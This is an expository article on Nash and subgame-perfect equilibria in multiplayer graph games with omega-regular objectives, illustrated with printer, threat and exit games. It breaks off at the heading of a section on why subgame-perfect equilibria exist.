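# Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in multiplayer games with infinite plays and omega-regular objectives

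## Players, infinite plays and omega-regular objectives

A multiplayer game on a graph models several agents whose choices jointly steer one system. The vertices of a finite directed graph stand for the system's possible states, the edges stand for the possible changes of state, and a token marks the current state. Each vertex belongs to one player, who decides where the token goes next whenever it arrives there. The token moves forever, and each player wins or loses according to the infinite path it follows. Several players may win on the same path.

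Game theorists mainly use two concepts to describe stable behaviour in such a game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A subgame-perfect equilibrium meets the same condition after every possible sequence of moves, even one that the players' strategies would never produce. John Nash published the first concept in 1950 and Reinhard Selten published the second in 1965, well before computer scientists took up either.

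Graph games developed in computer science. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre et al., 2023) places them in automata theory and logic, and in verification (checking a program against a specification) and synthesis (constructing a program from one). The classical version has two players with opposite aims, a system and its environment. In an example from *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025), the system is the controller of an automated dam. It chooses when to release water or supply electricity, and the environment determines rain, drought and power requests. A controller that releases water whenever the level is high prevents a flood in any weather.

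Assuming that the environment is hostile is cautious, because a strategy that wins against a hostile environment also wins against any other. Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with ω-regular Boolean objectives*, give two reasons to go beyond this assumption. Real environments usually have goals of their own, so a designer who assumes a hostile one may find no solution where one exists. Many modern systems also consist of modules with separate specifications, so each module is a player. Brice's dam, for example, belongs to a power grid with competing producers and many consumers, and its owner loses money if the grid operator rarely buys its electricity.

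### The arena and the players' strategies

An arena is a finite directed graph whose vertices are divided among the players. The owner of a vertex chooses which edge the token takes from there. Bertrand and colleagues assume, for technical convenience, that every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck. If a process ends, for example because a dam has flooded, the token loops at the last vertex forever.

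In this example, two computer processes, player 1 and player 2, share a printer. The arena has five vertices. At *idle*, player 1 either requests the printer, which moves the token to *ask*, or makes no request, which moves it straight to *turn*. From *ask* the token always moves to *turn*. At *turn*, player 2 either hands the printer over for one round, which moves the token to *grant*, or uses it, which moves the token to *keep*. From *grant* and *keep* the token returns to *idle*. Player 1 owns *idle*, *ask* and *grant*, and player 2 owns *turn* and *keep*.

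A play is an infinite path through the arena, and a history is a finite initial part of a play. The sequence *idle, ask, turn, keep, idle* is a history in which player 1 made a request and player 2 refused it. A strategy gives a player an edge to choose after every history that ends at one of that player's vertices, including histories that the player's own earlier choices rule out. If player 2 intends to hand over the printer in every round, the strategy must still specify what to do after a refusal. Subgame-perfect equilibrium depends on this requirement.

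A strategy profile contains one strategy per player. Once a starting vertex is fixed, a profile produces exactly one play, its outcome. The payoff vector of the outcome has one entry per player, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (Preferences finer than winning and losing, such as a wish to keep average costs low, need other payoffs.)

Suppose player 1 wins if a grant eventually follows every request, and player 2 wins if process 2 uses the printer infinitely often. If player 1 always asks and player 2 always keeps the printer, the token repeats *idle, ask, turn, keep* forever and the payoff vector is (0, 1). If player 2 always grants instead, it is (1, 0). If player 2 alternates between granting and keeping, both players win. The players' interests therefore differ but are not opposed, so a two-player zero-sum game could not model them.

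The alternating strategy needs one bit of memory, because at *turn* player 2 must know whether the last round ended in a grant. A Moore machine describes such a strategy with a finite set of memory states, a function that updates the state each time the token moves, and a function that picks an edge from the current state and vertex. A memoryless, or positional, strategy depends only on the current vertex. Player 2 has only two memoryless strategies in the printer game, always granting and always keeping.

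### Why the plays are infinite

Infinite plays are a practical model, although no real system runs forever and Brice concedes that the infinite horizon may look like a bold abstraction. A dam, for example, should meet every power request, and nobody can sensibly put an upper bound on the number of requests it will receive over its working life. An arbitrary cut-off would also affect the result. If the printer game stopped after a thousand rounds, a request that player 2 refused in the last round would count as a failure, although a system that kept running might have granted it a moment later.

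Backward induction solves a game with a last move by finding the best choice in each final position, then the best choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start. An infinite play has no last move, so backward induction has no starting point. However, if the arena is finite, the token must visit some vertices infinitely often, and from some moment on it visits no others. Most of the standard objectives refer to these recurring vertices.

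### The standard objectives

An objective is the set of plays that a player wins. The table follows Brihaye and colleagues' definitions. *F*, *G* and *R* are given sets of vertices.

| Objective | The player wins if the token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits *F* at least once | Process 1 gets the printer at least once |
| Safety | never visits *F* | The dam never floods |
| Büchi | visits *F* infinitely often | Process 2 uses the printer again and again |
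| Co-Büchi | visits *F* only finitely often | After some point, a network loses no more messages |
| Parity | meets an even number as the largest colour that recurs forever | Minor faults have colour 1, repairs 2, crashes 3, restarts 4, all else 0 |
| Muller | visits infinitely often a set of vertices that belongs to a given family | Both *grant* and *keep* recur, so each process keeps getting its share |
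| Rabin | for some pair (*G*, *R*) in a given list, visits *G* infinitely often and *R* only finitely often | At least one of two servers answers forever and crashes only finitely often |
| Streett | for every pair (*G*, *R*) in a given list, visits *R* infinitely often if it visits *G* infinitely often | Every process that keeps asking keeps getting served |

Parity is the least intuitive of these objectives. Each vertex has a number, called its colour, and the player wins if the largest recurring colour is even. In the fault example, the player can win despite recurring minor faults as long as repairs also recur, but only recurring restarts make up for recurring crashes. If neither faults nor crashes recur, the largest recurring colour is even, so the player wins.

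Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two colours. For a Büchi objective, the vertices in *F* have colour 2 and all others have colour 1. For a co-Büchi objective, the vertices in *F* have colour 1 and all others have colour 0. The complement of a reachability objective is a safety objective, the complement of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective, and the complement of a Rabin objective is the Streett objective with the same list of pairs. The complement of a parity objective is also a parity objective, since adding 1 to every colour swaps even and odd.

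Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Muller, Rabin and Streett objectives are prefix-independent, meaning that adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a play is winning. This holds because they depend only on which states occur infinitely often, and it makes them much easier to handle. Reachability and safety objectives are not prefix-independent, since a single visit to *F* on the first step settles the result.

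Player 1's objective in the printer game is not prefix-independent either. A play that repeats *idle, turn, keep* forever is a win for player 1, who never makes a request. If one unanswered request comes before the same repetition, player 1 loses. After a history, the rest of the game depends only on where the token is if the objectives are prefix-independent, but otherwise it may also depend on how the token got there.

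### From omega-regular objectives to colours

An objective is omega-regular if a finite automaton on infinite words recognizes its set of winning plays. The automaton reads the play vertex by vertex, changing state as it goes. Because the play never ends, the automaton accepts or rejects according to which states it visits infinitely often. All the objectives in the table are omega-regular. The requirement that, at every moment of the play, process 1 has had the printer at least as often as process 2 is not omega-regular. An automaton with finitely many states cannot track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit.

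Every omega-regular objective can be reduced to a parity objective because deterministic parity automata recognize every omega-regular set. In such an automaton, each state has a colour, each state and input determine a single next state, and the automaton accepts if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Robert McNaughton proved in 1966 that deterministic automata with a Muller condition recognize every omega-regular set, and the latest appearance record converts Muller conditions into parity conditions.

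The record is a list of all vertices, with the most recently visited first. When the token enters a vertex, the automaton notes the vertex's current position *i* in the list and moves it to the front. Suppose that the play visits exactly *m* vertices infinitely often. From some moment on, these fill the first *m* places of the list, and the largest position noted infinitely often is *m*, because the vertex in place *m* stays there until the token returns to it. The automaton therefore gives position *i* the colour 2*i* if the first *i* vertices on the list form a set in the Muller family, and 2*i* − 1 if they do not. The largest colour that recurs infinitely often is then even exactly when the set of vertices visited infinitely often belongs to the family. For *k* vertices, the automaton may need *k* · *k*! states.

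Most practical specifications need far fewer states. Player 1's objective in the printer game, that a grant eventually follows every request, needs an automaton with only two, *clear* and *open*. It starts in *clear*, moves to *open* when it reads *ask* and to *clear* when it reads *grant*, and stays where it is on every other vertex. *Clear* has colour 2 and *open* has colour 1. If some request is never granted, the automaton stays in *open* from then on, the only recurring colour is 1, and player 1 loses. If a grant follows every request, the automaton returns to *clear* infinitely often or stays there, and player 1 wins.

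Running the automaton alongside the arena turns this into a game with colours, played on the product graph. Each vertex of this graph pairs an arena vertex with the automaton's state after reading it, and belongs to the player who owns the arena vertex. Two of the ten pairs never occur, because *ask* always opens a request and *grant* always clears it.

| Vertex of the product | Owner | Colour for player 1 | Edges to |
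|---|---|---|---|
| idle/clear | player 1 | 2 | ask/open, turn/clear |
| ask/open | player 1 | 1 | turn/open |
| turn/clear | player 2 | 2 | grant/clear, keep/clear |
| turn/open | player 2 | 1 | grant/clear, keep/open |
| grant/clear | player 1 | 2 | idle/clear |
| keep/clear | player 2 | 2 | idle/clear |
| keep/open | player 2 | 1 | idle/open |
| idle/open | player 1 | 1 | ask/open, turn/open |

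The original arena has only one *turn* vertex, which does not show whether player 1 is waiting. The product has two versions of it, so the current vertex now shows this. Player 1's objective has become a Büchi objective and is therefore prefix-independent. Player 2's objective needs no automaton. For player 2, the two *keep* vertices get colour 2 and all others get colour 1. The finished game therefore has two colourings of the same graph, one per player.

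Because the automaton is deterministic, each history of the arena corresponds to exactly one history of the product. Strategies, outcomes and deviations therefore also correspond one to one, and a profile is an equilibrium in one game exactly when its counterpart is an equilibrium in the other. A nondeterministic automaton would not work, because it may have to guess how the play will continue, and in a game someone would have to commit to the guess before the other players had moved. The product can become large when there are many players. If each of *n* players needs a separate two-state automaton, it may contain up to 2ⁿ copies of the arena.

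### Who can force a win

Many results about equilibria depend on whether a single player can win even if all the others join forces against that player. The coalition game models this situation as a two-player zero-sum game between the player and all the others acting together. The others set aside their own objectives and try only to make that player lose. In the printer game, the coalition against player 1 is player 2, who no longer cares about printing.

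Both sides cannot have winning strategies from the same vertex, because playing these strategies against each other would produce a play that both sides win. It is less obvious that one side must have a winning strategy. For finite games, Hamkins (2025), in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, states the classical result that with two players and perfect information, either one player has a winning strategy or both have drawing strategies. If draws are impossible, one side can therefore always force a win. The proof uses backward induction, which is not available for infinite plays, and with the axiom of choice one can construct infinite games in which neither side has a winning strategy. Donald Martin's determinacy theorem of 1975 shows that this cannot happen for a large class of objectives that includes the omega-regular ones. Games with these objectives are determined, meaning that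 from each vertex exactly one side can force a win. A player's winning region is the set of vertices from which that player can force a win.

A short calculation using attractors finds the winning region for a Büchi objective. The attractor of a target is the set of vertices from which one side can force the token into that target. The computation starts with the target and repeatedly adds the attracting side's vertices that have at least one edge into the set, and the other side's vertices whose edges all lead into it.

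In the product game above, player 1's target consists of the four *clear* vertices. None of the *open* vertices joins the attractor, because from turn/open player 2 can go to keep/open, from there the token must go to idle/open, and both of player 1's choices lead back to turn/open. Player 2 can thus keep the token out of the target forever, so player 1 loses from the four *open* vertices. The next step removes them, along with any vertices from which player 2 can force the token into them. There are none, because player 1 can avoid asking at idle/clear. Player 1 can keep the token among the four remaining *clear* vertices, so the calculation ends and these vertices form player 1's winning region.

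So player 1 can force a win from the start, but only by never requesting the printer. After the first request, player 2 determines the result. In the profile where player 1 always requests the printer and player 2 always keeps it, player 1 loses from a vertex where player 1 could have forced a win.

A small change to the arena shows why the removal step is necessary. If we delete the edge from *idle* to *turn*, player 1 has to ask in every round. The *open* vertices are lost as before, but idle/clear is now lost too, because its only edge leads to ask/open. Then grant/clear, keep/clear and turn/clear are also lost, because player 2 can bring the token from each of them to idle/clear. Player 1 wins nowhere, although every *clear* vertex was initially in the target, because reaching the target once is not enough if player 2 can prevent a return.

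The same procedure extends to parity games with any number of colours. If the largest colour is even, it favours player 1. The procedure computes player 1's attractor to the vertices of that colour and sets it aside, which leaves a smaller game with fewer colours to solve by the same method. If the opponents win nowhere in the smaller game, player 1 wins the whole game by heading for the largest colour whenever the token is in the attractor and playing the winning strategy of the smaller game elsewhere. If the opponents win some part of the smaller game, they also win that part in the whole game, since player 1 has no edge from the smaller game into the attractor. The procedure then deletes that part together with the opponents' attractor to it, and starts again on what is left. If the largest colour is odd, the two sides swap roles.

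Every strategy this procedure produces chooses by the present vertex alone. This gives the second fact about zero-sum games that the study of equilibria needs, which is that in a parity game, whichever side wins from a vertex can win from there without memory. *Lasso Games* (2026) states this as the positional determinacy of parity games. The same is not true of Muller objectives. For example, a single player who owns the whole printer arena and wants both *grant* and *keep* to recur must sometimes choose one edge at *turn* and sometimes the other, which no memoryless strategy can do. On the product of the arena with a parity automaton for the objective, memoryless strategies suffice again, because the automaton's state holds the needed memory. A winning strategy for any omega-regular objective therefore needs at most as many memory states as the automaton has.

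There are finitely many memoryless strategies, so a computer could in principle find the winner by trying them all, but far faster methods exist. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, and parity games reduce to these.

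## Nash equilibrium: which plays threats can sustain

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the printer game, it is not a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to always request the printer and player 2 to always keep it, because player 1 could win instead by never requesting it.

A strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. With payoffs of 0 and 1, a player who already wins cannot do better, so σ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player who loses on its outcome could win by such a change.

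Brice traces the idea of Nash equilibrium to the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who used it in 1838 under another name. Cournot and Nash both had economics in mind. If several firms want to coordinate but do not trust each other, they can agree on a Nash equilibrium, because no firm gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The definition does not rule out that two firms might both gain by breaking it together.

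When one player deviates, the other players' strategies stay the same, but their moves may change, because a strategy also specifies moves for histories in which a player has deviated. For example, player 2's strategy can be to share the printer as long as player 1 behaves in a certain way, and to keep it forever if player 1 does anything else. Player 2 then responds to a deviation by keeping the printer, without changing strategy. Such threats can sustain plays that some players would otherwise abandon.

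### The plays that can be equilibrium outcomes

The worst threat against player *i* is that all the others will join forces to make player *i* lose. This is the coalition game against player *i*, and *W*ᵢ denotes player *i*'s winning region in it. Outside *W*ᵢ, the others can force player *i* to lose.

If every player's objective is prefix-independent, a play is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player *i* who loses on it, the play visits no vertex in *W*ᵢ that belongs to player *i*. Brice describes this as folklore. Ummels proved a version of it for a much larger class of prefix-independent objectives than the omega-regular ones in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (2008).

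To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that player *i* loses on the outcome π of a Nash equilibrium, although π visits a vertex *v* that player *i* owns and that lies in *W*ᵢ. Player *i* could follow the original strategy until the play reaches *v*, then switch to a winning strategy of the coalition game. That strategy wins against anything the other players do, including any punishment their strategies prescribe. Because the objective is prefix-independent, the moves before *v* don't affect whether player *i* wins, so player *i* wins the whole play. Player *i* therefore gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium.

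For the converse, take a play π on which no loser passes such a vertex. The following strategies form a Nash equilibrium with outcome π. Everyone follows π until some player *j* leaves it. All the others then drop their own objectives and play a strategy that wins the coalition game against *j* from the vertex where *j* left. They do this forever, even if the token later returns to a vertex of π.

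These strategies produce π, and nobody gains by deviating. A player who wins on π has nothing to gain. Suppose player *i* loses on π and leaves it at a vertex *v*. Player *i* owns *v*, because only the owner can choose a different edge, so by assumption *v* is not in *W*ᵢ. Since the coalition game is determined, the others have a winning strategy from *v*. Whatever player *i* does from *v* on, the rest of the play is a loss for player *i*, and so is the play as a whole.

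The proof uses determinacy only in this second half. Without it, there might be a vertex from which neither player *i* nor the coalition could force a win, and the others would have no sure punishment there. Both halves use prefix-independence. The corresponding argument in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022), for players who want a high long-run average reward, also relies on it, because it makes the punishment work no matter when it starts.

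The punishing players must agree on whom to punish. They can do so without communicating because only one player moves at a time and everyone can see who left the play. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) formalizes the rule for choosing whom to punish as a function *P* that labels every history.

- As long as the history is a beginning of π, its label is ⊥, which means that nobody has deviated.
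- When the history first departs from π, its label becomes the player who owned the last vertex before the departure.
- After that the label never changes.

A player who sees the label ⊥ takes the next edge of π, and a player who sees the label *j* punishes player *j*. If someone else deviates during the punishment, the others ignore it. Ignoring it does not affect the equilibrium, because the definition only covers changes by one player.

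Ummels instead requires that a play on which player *i* loses never visit *W*ᵢ, whoever owns the vertices. The two conditions are equivalent. Every edge from another player's vertex in *W*ᵢ leads to a vertex in *W*ᵢ, because otherwise the coalition could take an edge out of *W*ᵢ and win from there. The token therefore stays in *W*ᵢ until it reaches a vertex of player *i*. If it never reaches one, player *i* has no more choices to make, so the play is consistent with player *i*'s winning strategy, and player *i* wins.

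By this condition, the Nash equilibrium outcomes of the printer game are exactly the plays that both players win. Player 1 wins in every equilibrium because the play starts at idle/clear, which belongs to player 1 and lies in player 1's winning region. Player 2 also wins in every equilibrium, because player 2 can force a win from anywhere by keeping the printer in every round, and the token reaches one of player 2's *turn* vertices in every round. One equilibrium outcome is the play on which player 1 always asks and player 2 alternates between granting and keeping.

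If we delete the edge from *idle* to *turn*, so that player 1 has to ask in every round, player 1's winning region is empty, as the attractor calculation showed. Player 2 can still win from everywhere. Every play on which process 2 uses the printer infinitely often is now an equilibrium outcome, including the one on which player 2 never hands it over and player 1 loses. Player 1 could not force player 2 to share in the original game either, but was protected there by the option of not asking.

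### The threat game

A smaller game isolates the effect of a threat. Player 1 owns the starting vertex *a* and moves the token to *s* or *b*. Player 2 owns *b* and moves the token to *x* or *y*. Once the token reaches *s*, *x* or *y*, it stays there forever. Player 1 has the Büchi objective with the set {*x*} and wins only if the play ends in *x*. Player 2 has the Büchi objective with the set {*s*, *x*} and wins if the play ends in *s* or *x*.

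| Vertex | Owner | Edges to | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) if the token stays there | In *W*₁ | In *W*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | player 1 | *s*, *b* | cannot stay | no | yes |
| *b* | player 2 | *x*, *y* | cannot stay | no | yes |
| *s* | player 2 | *s* | (0, 1) | no | yes |
| *x* | player 2 | *x* | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| *y* | player 2 | *y* | (0, 0) | no | no |

The last two columns come from attractors. Player 1's target is {*x*}. Its attractor does not contain *b*, because player 2 can move from there to *y*. It does not contain *a*, because neither edge from *a* leads to *x*. So *W*₁ = {*x*}. Player 2's target is {*s*, *x*}. Its attractor contains *b*, because player 2 can move from there to *x*. It therefore also contains *a*, because player 1's only edges from *a* lead to *s* and *b*. From any vertex in this attractor, player 2 can bring the token to *s* or *x*, where it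 stays, so *W*₂ = {*a*, *b*, *s*, *x*}.

Only three plays start at *a*. The play that ends in *s* is an equilibrium outcome with payoffs (0, 1), because player 2 wins and player 1, who loses, has only the vertex *a* on it, which is not in *W*₁. The play that ends in *x* is an equilibrium outcome with payoffs (1, 1), because both players win. The play that ends in *y* is not an equilibrium outcome, because player 2 loses on it after passing *b*, which belongs to player 2 and lies in *W*₂.

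Each player has a single decision in this game and hence only two strategies, so we can also check all four profiles directly.

| Player 1 at *a* | Player 2 at *b* | Play ends in | Payoffs | Who gains by changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to *s* | to *x* | *s* | (0, 1) | player 1, by moving to *b* |
| to *s* | to *y* | *s* | (0, 1) | nobody |
| to *b* | to *x* | *x* | (1, 1) | nobody |
| to *b* | to *y* | *y* | (0, 0) | player 2, by moving to *x* |

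The first two profiles produce the same play and differ only in what player 2 would do at *b*, which the play never reaches. If player 2 would move to *x*, player 1 can win by going to *b*. If player 2 would move to *y*, player 1 cannot win, so going to *s* is no worse than going to *b*. Only the threat to move to *y* keeps player 1 from going to *b*, and player 2 would lose by carrying it out. A Nash equilibrium permits such a threat, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium does not.

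Brice and Bruyère, in *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*, both use small games of this kind. In Bruyère's example, player 2 moves first, and one equilibrium gives both players 2 while another gives both 1. In the worse equilibrium, player 2 avoids the branch that leads to (2, 2) because player 1 threatens to choose (0, 0) there. With numerical payoffs, threats can sustain a play if the owner of each vertex on it receives at least the largest payoff that the owner could secure from that vertex against all the other players.

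### Goals already met and goals already missed

The proof above does not directly cover reachability and safety objectives because they are not prefix-independent, but it works if we replace vertices by histories. A play is then an equilibrium outcome exactly when no history along it ends at a vertex of a losing player who could still force a win from there, given that history. Both halves of the proof work as before, since the winning strategy and the punishment now take the history into account.

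For a safety objective, the test should check a loser's vertices only up to the first visit to the forbidden set. Suppose that a storm floods a dam once, whatever its controller does, and that the token then moves to a vertex where the controller can prevent all further floods. The controller wins the coalition game that starts at this vertex. But the controller's objective was that the dam never flood, so no deviation after the storm can turn the loss into a win. A test based only on vertices would wrongly rule out every play of this game, while a test based on histories allows them all.

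With reachability, the token never visits a loser's goal, so the goal is unmet at every point of the play and the vertex test is correct for losers. The test can be wrong for winners if we ask whether the rest of the play is still good enough, as we may for prefix-independent objectives. Suppose that process 1 needs the printer once and gets it in the first round. Later the token passes a vertex from which player 1 could force another grant, and no further grant follows. The rest of the play, taken by itself, is a loss that player 1 could have avoided, but player 1 has already won and has no reason to deviate.

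An automaton can store one bit for each player, recording whether the token has visited that player's set *F*. On the product of the arena with this automaton, each objective depends only on the final value of a bit that can change at most once, so it is prefix-independent and the original characterization applies. *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (2012) constructs an equilibrium play that is a lasso, a finite path followed by a loop repeated forever. The loop visits no goal that the path before it has missed, so the bits no longer change once the token enters the loop. The other players punish the first player to leave the lasso, as before.

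### Why an equilibrium always exists

So far nothing guarantees that any play meets the condition. Nash proved that every finite matrix game, where the players choose once, simultaneously, has an equilibrium if they can choose at random. In graph games with omega-regular objectives, determinacy guarantees an equilibrium even without random choices.

Suppose first that all the objectives are parity objectives. Let each player *i* move arbitrarily until the token enters *W*ᵢ, then play a winning strategy in the coalition game, and let π be the resulting play. If π enters *W*ᵢ, player *i* wins, because a winning strategy succeeds whatever the other players do. So if player *i* loses, π never enters *W*ᵢ. The play π therefore meets the condition and is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

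The strategies that produced π may not form an equilibrium themselves, because they contain no punishments. In the threat game, player 1 cannot force a win from *a*, so might arbitrarily choose *s*. Player 2 can force a win from the start and plans to move from *b* to *x*. These choices form the first profile in the table of four, where player 1 would gain by moving to *b*. To get an equilibrium with the same outcome, we have to add the punishment by changing player 2's move from *x* to *y*.

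For other omega-regular objectives, the argument gives an equilibrium on the product of the arena with the players' parity automata, and this equilibrium translates back to one in the original game.

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004), in *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, proved that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and gave an algorithm that computes one. Bruyère credits the existence theorem to them and to Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels (2008). The theorem extends to all win-or-lose games with Borel objectives, the very large class that Martin's determinacy theorem covers. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) acknowledges that the idea of deriving equilibria for many players from the determinacy of two-player games also appears in work by Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan. Its constructions start from winning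 strategies for the two-player games, so an algorithm that finds those strategies also yields an equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium may not exist when payoffs take infinitely many values. In a one-player example that Bruyère describes, the player can loop at the starting vertex any number of times before leaving. Leaving after *k* loops gives a payoff of *k*, and looping forever gives 0. No strategy is an equilibrium, because a player who plans to leave would gain by looping once more, and a player who plans to loop forever would gain by leaving after one loop. This cannot happen with only two payoffs, because a player who can improve on a loss gets a win, which is the best payoff. *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (2012) shows that the same method of optimal play plus punishment works for a broad class of games in which players minimize a cost, provided that the corresponding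 coalition games have optimal strategies.

Even where an equilibrium must exist, it may be a poor one. Ummels points out that the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues may return an equilibrium in which everybody loses even though everybody wins in another. For example, suppose the threat game is changed so that player 2 no longer wins at *s* and the payoffs there are (0, 0). Player 2 can then no longer force a win from *a*, because player 1 can go to *s*. The play that ends in *s* is still an equilibrium outcome because of the threat at *b*, and both players lose on it. Both would win at *x*, but they would have to change their strategies together to get there. If only player 1 changed, player 2 would move to *y*, and if only player 2 changed, the token would still never reach *b*.

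A designer usually wants an equilibrium in which particular players win. The characterization reduces finding one to a path search. One chooses which players lose, removes their winning regions from the arena, and searches the rest for a play in which exactly those players lose. The difficulty of the search depends on the type of objective and the number of players.

### Punishment in repeated games

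Game theorists already used punishments of this kind in repeated games, where the same players play the same one-round game over and over. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, both players defect. If they play forever and care about their average payoff, they can sustain cooperation by each planning to defect forever once the other has defected. A player who deviates then gets 5 in one round and at most 1 in every later round, so their long-run average is at most 1 instead of 3.

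The folk theorem generalizes this example. Roughly, if players care about long-run averages, any average payoffs they can achieve together are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what that player could secure against all the others. This lower bound has the same role as the value of the coalition game, and Ummels notes that the proof of the graph characterization uses the same threat strategies as the folk theorems.

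In a repeated game, however, every round begins from the same position, so each player has one lower bound that holds throughout. On a graph, what a player can secure depends on where the token is, and one move can change it permanently. In the threat game, player 2 can force a win at *b* but is certain to lose at *y*. The graph condition therefore applies at every vertex along the play, not just to the final payoffs. Players of a repeated game can also reach intermediate payoffs by alternating between results, whereas in the threat game the token ends up staying in *s*, *x* or *y* forever.

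The punishments differ in whether the punisher has an interest in carrying them out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the punisher does, because if one player is going to defect forever, the other can do no better than to defect as well. At *b* in the threat game, player 2 can win by moving to *x* and loses by punishing player 1.

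## Subgame-perfect equilibrium: which threats remain credible

Player 2's threat in the threat game costs player 2 nothing as long as it works, because the token then never reaches *b*.

Brice gives the example of a parking lot that cars enter and leave through an entrance too narrow for two. The drivers agree on who has priority, and that if anyone goes out of turn, all the others will stop driving for good. This protocol is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by causing a permanent standstill. But the threat is not credible, because the other drivers have destinations of their own and would not give them up just because one car went out of turn.

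Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium to exclude non-credible threats. He shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi for this work.

### Subgames

The subgame after a history that ends at a vertex *v* starts at *v* on the same arena, and its payoffs are those of the whole play, including the history. Each player's strategy for the whole game gives a strategy for the subgame, which makes the choices the original strategy would make after the history and any later moves. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the strategies it gives for the subgame form a Nash equilibrium there.

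The starting vertex by itself is a history, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. With payoffs of 0 and 1, a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when there is no history after which some player loses but could win by changing only their own strategy.

If all objectives are prefix-independent, a subgame depends only on the vertex where it starts, so a finite arena has finitely many different subgames. Players may still move differently after different histories that end at the same vertex, and the strategy profile must be a Nash equilibrium after each of these histories.

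The threat game has two Nash equilibria. In the first, player 1 moves to *s* and player 2 would move from *b* to *y*. This profile is not subgame-perfect, because after the history *a, b* player 2 loses by moving to *y* and would win by moving to *x*. In the second, player 1 moves to *b* and player 2 moves to *x*. Both players win from *a* and from *b*, so neither can gain by deviating after any history. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the outcome *s* and leaves (1, 1) as the only payoff vector. Grädel (2016), in *Logic and Games*, uses a game with the same payoffs and calls the surviving equilibrium the natural solution.

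Nash equilibria can be far worse than the one that ends in *s*. In a win-or-lose version of another example of Grädel's, the vertices are numbered from *n* down to 0, and a token starts at *n*. Player *i* owns vertex *i* and either keeps the token there or passes it down to vertex *i* − 1. All *n* players win if the token reaches 0, and otherwise they all lose. Suppose there are at least two players and everyone plans to keep the token forever. Nobody can win by changing strategy alone, because at least one other player would still keep the token. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which all *n* players lose, although they would all win if everyone passed the token down.

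Subgame perfection rules this out. At vertex 1, player 1 can win without help, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the token must eventually move from 1 to 0. Player 2 can therefore win from vertex 2 by moving the token to vertex 1, so in equilibrium player 2 must win from vertex 2. Repeating this argument up to vertex *n* shows that every player wins in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The exit game

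In other games the stricter concept changes nothing. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow entrance. Either driver can back out to let the other through, and if neither does, both stay stuck. The exit game models this situation. Player 1 owns the starting vertex *p* and either exits to *e1* or waits, which moves the token to *q*. Player 2 owns *q* and either exits to *e2* or waits, which moves the token back to *p*. Once the token reaches *e1* or *e2*, it stays there forever. Each player wins only if the other exits.

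| Vertex where the token stays | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|
| *e1* | (0, 1) |
| *e2* | (1, 0) |
| neither, because nobody ever exits | (0, 0) |

Neither player can force the other to exit, so *W*₁ = {*e2*} and *W*₂ = {*e1*}. The token enters *e2* only when player 1 wins and *e1* only when player 2 wins, so no play visits the winning region of a player who loses that play. Every play is therefore the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, and all three payoff vectors are possible in equilibrium.

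To see what subgame perfection removes, we start with the four profiles of memoryless strategies. Only *p* and *q* offer a choice, so for these profiles it is enough to check the subgames that start there.

| Player 1 at *p* | Player 2 at *q* | Payoffs from *p* | Subgame-perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exits | exits | (0, 1) | no, player 1 would win by waiting |
| exits | waits | (0, 1) | yes |
| waits | exits | (1, 0) | yes |
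| waits | waits | (0, 0) | yes |

In the second row, player 2 wins from both vertices. Player 1 loses from both but cannot do better, because player 2 never exits. The third row is the same with the players exchanged. In the last row, both players lose, and either would still lose by exiting.

All three payoff vectors therefore occur in subgame-perfect equilibria, including that of the standoff, in which both players lose. If player 2 always waits, player 1 can wait any number of times before exiting, or never exit, and the profile is subgame-perfect in each case. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so every play from *p* is a subgame-perfect outcome, and the refinement rules out no plays.

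At *b* in the threat game, player 2 gives up a win by punishing player 1. At *q* in the exit game, player 2 loses by exiting and also loses by waiting if player 1 plans to wait, so the threat to wait forever does not require giving up a win. With win-or-lose payoffs, subgame perfection removes only threats that require the punisher to give up a win, so a punisher who loses either way may still carry out the threat.

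Suppose that the payoffs at *x* in the threat game are (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). Player 2 now loses at *b* whatever happens, so moving to *y* is as good as moving to *x*. The threat is therefore credible, and the outcome *s* is subgame-perfect again. Credibility in this weak sense requires only that the punisher would not gain by abandoning the punishment, not that the punisher gains from it. One may doubt that a driver who is stuck either way would sit there forever, but the payoffs give the driver no reason to back out.

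### Why a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists

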